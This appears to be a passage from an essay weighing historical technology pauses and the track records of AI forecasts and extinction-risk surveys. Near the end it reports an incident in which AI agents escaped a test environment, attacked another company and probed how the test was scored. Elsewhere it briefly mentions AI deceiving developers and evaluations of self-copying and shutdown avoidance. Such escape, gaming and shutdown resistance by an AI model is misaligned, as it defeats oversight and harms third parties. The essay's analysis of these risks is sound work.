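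Besides the evidence, other pressures influenced the decision. Universities feared falling behind competitors, companies wanted to make drugs, and scientists lobbied hard against turning the rules into law. The historian Susan Wright has argued that these pressures mattered more than the official account suggests. But the later record supports the decision. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in 1982, and decades of work with ordinary recombinant DNA have not produced the epidemics people feared.

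The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments is one of the clearest historical cases of restraint followed by absorption. It is weaker evidence that restraint prevents disasters, because the feared disaster would probably not have happened anyway. If tests had shown that the danger was real, scientists would have had to keep the bans for decades, against strong commercial pressure. The pause worked among people who published their results and cared what their colleagues thought. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, and at about the same time the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that would use the new methods.

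### Time, warnings, actors and trials

Both histories suggest that people need time, among other things, to deal with a dangerous invention. The NIH rules on recombinant DNA came 23 months after Berg's letter, and biology did not change beyond recognition in between. In the fastest case of the worked example on AI research, software becomes a thousand times better in under 20 months, so rules that took 23 months would arrive after the systems they were meant for had become obsolete. In the slow case, there would be time for several rounds of rules.

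People also need warnings they can see. Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon does, and the Cuban crisis frightened both governments into talking. But almost nobody knew about the torpedo on B-59 for forty years, so it could not influence policy during that time. An AI system that deceived its developers would pose a similar problem, because the failures most worth learning from would be the hardest to notice.

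The number of people who can cause a disaster also matters. Nuclear bombs need scarce materials that inspectors can look for, and according to Bostrom no group other than a state is believed to have had one. Training the most advanced AI also takes rare and expensive equipment, which governments can control. But a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Access to AI can therefore be limited at first, like access to the bomb, but can become harder to limit, as with the battery and glass in Bostrom's story.

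Biologists settled the argument over recombinant DNA mainly through repeated trials. They could begin with a weakened bacterium in a sealed room, watch what happened and relax one rule at a time. The physicists of 1945 could not test on a small scale whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, so they had to trust a calculation. AI developers can run many small trials, but if MIRI is right that these reveal little about stronger systems, the first system able to take control would be a test more like the one in 1945. Any calculation made beforehand would be much less reliable, because nobody has an equation that predicts what an AI system will try to do.

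## The forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

We have no equation for what an AI system will try to do, so anyone who wants to know the odds has to rely on people's judgement. The usual reason to trust a forecaster is a good record. Kurzweil and Vinge both made predictions with dates, long enough ago that we can check many of them.

### Kurzweil's predictions

In 2010 Kurzweil graded the predictions for 2009 that he had made a decade earlier in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His admirers usually quote the combined figure for the first two groups, 86 per cent.

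Other people gave Kurzweil much lower marks. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009, and they rated only about four in ten as true or weakly true. In 2020 he did the same with about a hundred predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. Part of the gap arises because Kurzweil tended to count a prediction as correct once a product existed, even if hardly anyone used it.

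His best predictions were about computing. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He also foresaw widespread wireless access to the internet. But he thought people would dictate most of their text by 2009, and that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by 2019. He put the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations a second. A graphics card costing about $1,000 in 2019 performed roughly 13 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, less than a thousandth as many.

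He did worse on medicine and the body. He expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019. The actual figure that year was about 73 worldwide and 79 in the United States. American life expectancy had risen by only about two years in the previous two decades, so his forecast was off by much more than a few years. Better chips do not shorten clinical trials by much, and researchers have to wait to find out how long a treatment makes people live.

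His date for human-level AI, 2029, therefore deserves more weight than his dates for merging, which depend on nanorobots in the bloodstream. He has kept to 2029 since 1999, when most researchers thought it absurdly early. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges talk to each candidate for two hours and try to identify the machine. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the machine for the human 73 per cent of the time. Two hours with an expert judge is a much harder test, and the bet is still open.

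### Vinge's window

Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still about four years away. In the essay's opening summary, he made the bolder claim that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without anyone demonstrating a machine that surpassed people in general ability.

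Developments since then have made Vinge's forecast look more plausible. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that make it better at making further changes. But the essay cautions that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. If a superhuman system appeared in 2035, Vinge would have been wrong, but by much less than many people who dismissed him.

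Earlier optimists missed by more. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000, and in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in a 1972 poll by Donald Michie at University College London, described in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take at least fifty years, which could still turn out to be right.

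### Failed alarms and failed dismissals

Warnings of disaster have a poor record. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The decade's famines were terrible, but they killed a small fraction of that number. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

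Confident reassurances have been wrong too. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the same month.

Forecasters have recently made similar mistakes about AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions for MATH, a test of competition maths problems. The forecasters expected the best AI system to score about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it scored 50 per cent.

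The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American nonprofit, ran a larger test in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

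The specialists were less wrong, but that may not be a reason to prefer their views on extinction. When FRI compared participants' early accuracy with their long-term forecasts, it found little sign that the more accurate forecasters held different views on existential risk. Having underestimated what AI can do is a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but it isn't evidence about whether such systems would kill anyone.

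### What forecasters say about extinction

The surveys cover different events. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because this includes disempowerment, someone could answer 20 per cent while expecting no deaths. FRI has asked about extinction, which it defined in its tournament as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

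| Who answered, and when | What AI would cause | By when | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3 per cent |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1 per cent |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years | 2100 | 12 per cent |
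| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date given | 5 per cent |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date given | 10 per cent |
| FRI's expert panel, May–June 2026 | Death of at least 10 per cent of people | 2050 | 2 per cent |
| FRI's expert panel, May–June 2026 | Death of at least 10 per cent of people | 2100 | 5 per cent |

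Most of these figures are out of date. AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, but, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) points out, researchers had answered the questions more than eighteen months earlier. They had not seen the AI agents of 2026 or the incidents those agents caused. Only the last two rows come from people who had seen at least the first months of 2026.

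In the December 2024 survey the average answer was 18 per cent, well above the median, because some researchers gave very high figures. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which seems fair. Opinion has shifted less since 2023 than the doubling of the median suggests. People like round numbers, so a modest shift can move the median straight from 5 to 10 per cent, and the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

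The newest expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the questions, which cover catastrophes from any source as well as those AI causes directly. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any source at 4.2 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100, and attributed about half of the danger to AI. These figures don't necessarily show a fall from the 12 per cent of 2022, because the panel has different members.

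In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute also asked four leading AI models how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is by 2050. Their median answer was 6 per cent, three times the experts' figure, and individual answers ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI models now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this success carries over to unusual ones.

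Researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, the same as the human researchers' latest answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements, because the models have probably learned from published polls. If a model repeats what experts said, its agreement with them is not further evidence for the 10 per cent figure.

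### How the question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question asked about AI advances in general, and 10 per cent when it asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second danger is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

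The format of the answer can matter even more. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director discusses how hard it is to get sensible answers about very unlikely events. When FRI asked members of the public for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2 per cent. When it asked another group for odds of "1 in X" and showed them examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 30 million. Many people who write 2 per cent seem to mean only that extinction is unlikely.

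Forecasts also depend on how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, was enough to count as catastrophic. Their estimates therefore can't be compared directly with that of FRI's panel, which put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent.

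Even careful organisations can mix up these events. FRI writes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction at 25 per cent. He told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. FRI also revised a published result after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The institute had reported a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. A panellist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect some colleagues to call it rapid.

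The results also depend on who replies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2016 took part. By December 2024, the response rate was 10 per cent of nearly 20,000 invited. Of the 1,489 who answered the extinction questions, 51 per cent gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. If everyone else invited would have given a lower chance than that, the true share among all those invited would be about 4 per cent. If they all would have given at least 10 per cent, it would be about 96 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone is not enough to determine where the true share lies between them.

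Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who expect doom. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high. But researchers at the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

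Small groups chosen for their interest in the subject give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which used a slightly different question, reports a median answer of about 50 per cent before a public event on AI risk at Harvard. In interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the interviewers found these people largely through their own contacts and admit that the sample is not representative. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Both results can be true, since someone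 may give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

### Why nobody can score these forecasts

We can judge a weather forecaster by checking whether it rained on about one in ten of the days she gave a 10 per cent chance of rain. We cannot check forecasts of human extinction this way, because there are no past cases to count. The usual remedy for a vague prediction is to set a deadline and wait. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) explains that this does not work for extinction, because if the prediction comes true, nobody will be left to acknowledge that it was right.

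Survival would not settle much either. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 20 per cent and another gives it 0.12 per cent. If 2100 arrives without one, the evidence favours the second forecaster by

(1 − 0.0012) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 1.25

or five to four. Seventy-four years of waiting would hardly change the mind of a reasonable person who had started out leaning towards the first.

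Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that these numbers come from no validated model or method, and that governments should not base costly policies on them. They are right that stating a guess precisely does not make it more reliable. But a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how much precaution is worthwhile, and it will rely on somebody's guess to do so. The surveys are good evidence that many informed people do not consider the danger negligible, but very poor evidence for whether the probability is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

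### When forecasters expect human-level AI

Timelines are easier to check because people will be around to see whether they were right. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

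Researchers sometimes move their dates later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when another team asked some of the 2016 respondents again three years later, their date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The dates also depend on the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task, although an occupation is presumably made of tasks. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

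The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects human-level AI later than the AI Impacts respondents do. In spring 2026 its experts thought that most panellists would probably agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median forecast for the year of that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. This too is a forecast of what a panel will say. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", a category that roughly fits electricity, had risen from 38 to 53 per cent since the panel's first survey.

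None of these surveys included a question about how likely people are to merge with machines, so there is no comparable figure for Kurzweil's version of the Singularity. The extinction questions also leave unclear whether merging would count as extinction. In an online discussion about how to define such questions, one participant counted successors that humanity had chosen, such as emulated minds, as human, whereas Joy would presumably have counted the same future as the end of humanity.

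### Why the two camps disagree

In spring 2023 FRI recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them debate for eight weeks to see whether they would come to agree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group changed its view much. At the end, the worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

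The researchers compared four explanations for the disagreement and found evidence against two of them. The participants had taken part seriously and understood each other's arguments, so ignorance of the other side was not the cause. They also differed little over what would happen by 2030. The researchers found more support for the other two explanations, which were different expectations about the decades after 2030 and different general views of how the world works. The sceptics thought that great changes usually come slowly, that people adapt, and that anyone predicting something unprecedented needs very strong evidence. The worried group thought creating something cleverer than people was dangerous unless somebody could show it was safe.

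Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do harm and how severe the harm would be. With only 22 participants, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is informative.

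Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and later revised. They used language models to split what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into separate premises. They then compared optimists' arguments on existential risk with pessimists', more than 9,000 pairs in all, to find where each disagreement began. Of these starting points, 40 per cent concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and only 11 per cent values.

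Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot permanently control a superintelligence, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and argues that every technological breakthrough in history has produced countermeasures. Yampolskiy accepts this history but doubts that it applies to AI, because countermeasures take practice and humanity gets no second chance after an extinction.

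The method has weaknesses. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the models had to infer many unstated premises, including more than four in ten of the premises about values. The study also did not cover merging with machines, where values probably matter more. When it separately compared views on AI companions, a third of the disagreements were about values, because the speakers differed over whether a relationship with a machine can be genuine. Joy and Kurzweil's argument over whether a merged person is still human looks more like the dispute about companions.

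The dispute over an intelligence explosion seems to be mainly about causes and timing. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading people from AI companies and universities. They broadly agreed that AI could help improve AI, but disagreed about how soon and how explosively, with academics more sceptical than company researchers. The company researchers have more to gain from believing in an explosion, but they can also see results that nobody else has seen.

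### What would change their minds

FRI asked its debaters which events before 2030 would change their forecasts the most, and people on both sides have named others since:

- **Independent tests of survival skills.** The sceptics would worry more if evaluators such as METR found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group would relax somewhat if evaluators had found nothing of the kind by 2030.
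- **A discontinuity.** Recursive self-improvement might change Narayanan's mind, but faster programming would not, since he already expects that.
- **Slower progress than predicted.** Daniel Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and that he now thought of the key date as around 2030.

The events of 2026 come close to the first of these. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of them took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored. This is more than most sceptics expected in 2023, but the agents were not running on their own resources, and OpenAI contained them.

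The debaters estimated that learning the answer to one of their best questions would close the gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point out of twenty.
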